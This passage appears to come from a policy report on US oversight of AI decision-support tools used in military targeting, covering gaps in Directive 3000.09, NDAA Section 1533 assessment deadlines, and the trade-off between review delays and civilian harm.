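*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports broad agreement that commanders may lawfully rely on automated help, but only within limits, because people must keep control of targeting decisions. The exact limits are in dispute. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A commander who knows that nobody has tested the software in snow would find it hard to defend relying on its score for a target in snow.

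### Gaps in US policy

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. On their reading, the directive applies to a missile that picks its own target, but not to software that recommends a building to the officer launching an ordinary missile. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption behind such distinctions, that such software merely assists people and is therefore fairly harmless.

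Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to update the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, logs that auditors can follow, and the same legal review for the software that weapons receive. Operators would also have to review each AI-generated target at every stage. Lowrance and colleagues consider checking everything too slow in some situations. If each target went through four stages of ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 667 hours of work.

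The Pentagon has six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. But they come from a 2021 memo, not a formal instruction, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 planned efforts to put them into practice were incomplete (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

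Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act is binding and sets four deadlines. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the text.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard assessment framework |
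| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with it |

The Pentagon must brief Congress after each step, but it does not appear to have announced whether it set up the team on time. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer has to lead the team. That official's office also contains the understaffed responsible AI division, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that it address the shortage.

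Even if the Pentagon meets every deadline, some tools may not be assessed. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, so specialised tools such as the gunship's weaponeering models could fall outside the requirement despite their role in lethal strikes. The section calls for performance standards and testing procedures but doesn't mention calibration, so the Pentagon could comply without comparing stated probabilities with results. It also doesn't specify what must happen if a system performs badly.

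Other recent measures leave much of this unresolved. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes reliability one of its aims (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither assigns the work on reliability to an office nor funds it. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

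### The cost of delay

Opponents of tighter rules point out that delays can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asked how many people had died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that approving a target in the campaign against Islamic State in Syria could take more than 45 days.

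Nobody can know how many lives an earlier strike on Omar would have saved. Both delays came from approval rules, not from requirements to test software. Deptula supports AI tools that look for civilians near a target, and faster checks could shorten such delays. But he would not use these tools against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day.

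People also make serious mistakes without AI, as the Belgrade bombing and the staff's plans in DASH-3 showed. Keeping a well-tested tool out of use until it is perfect could lead to avoidable deaths. It is fairer to judge the tool by whether staff do better with it than without it, which is one reason the Defense Innovation Unit's three-way comparison matters.

Haste also carries risks. A defence official told the magazine that civilians face a much higher risk when forces use speed to their advantage. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, recalled declining to bomb buildings that fighters in an Afghan town were using to shoot at an American convoy. The fire did not seem effective, and a gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. Kane and Chaudhry, who favour wider adoption of AI, add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose because operators will bypass tools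 they don't trust.

Whether a check saves lives overall depends on numbers that neither side has published. Suppose ten of 100 proposed strikes are aimed at wrongly identified objects, and each of those ten would kill five civilians. A check stops eight of them and saves 40 people, but meanwhile 20 real launchers escape. The check saves 20 lives overall if each of those launchers later kills one person, but leads to 20 more deaths overall if each kills three.

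Many of the proposed requirements add little or no delay to a strike, such as testing software before a war, recording dates, keeping logs and showing identification separately. Checks between detection and attack are harder to decide on, because even a short one may let a launcher escape if it is about to drive away. They are less of a problem for a building chosen before the war, which will usually still be there an hour later.
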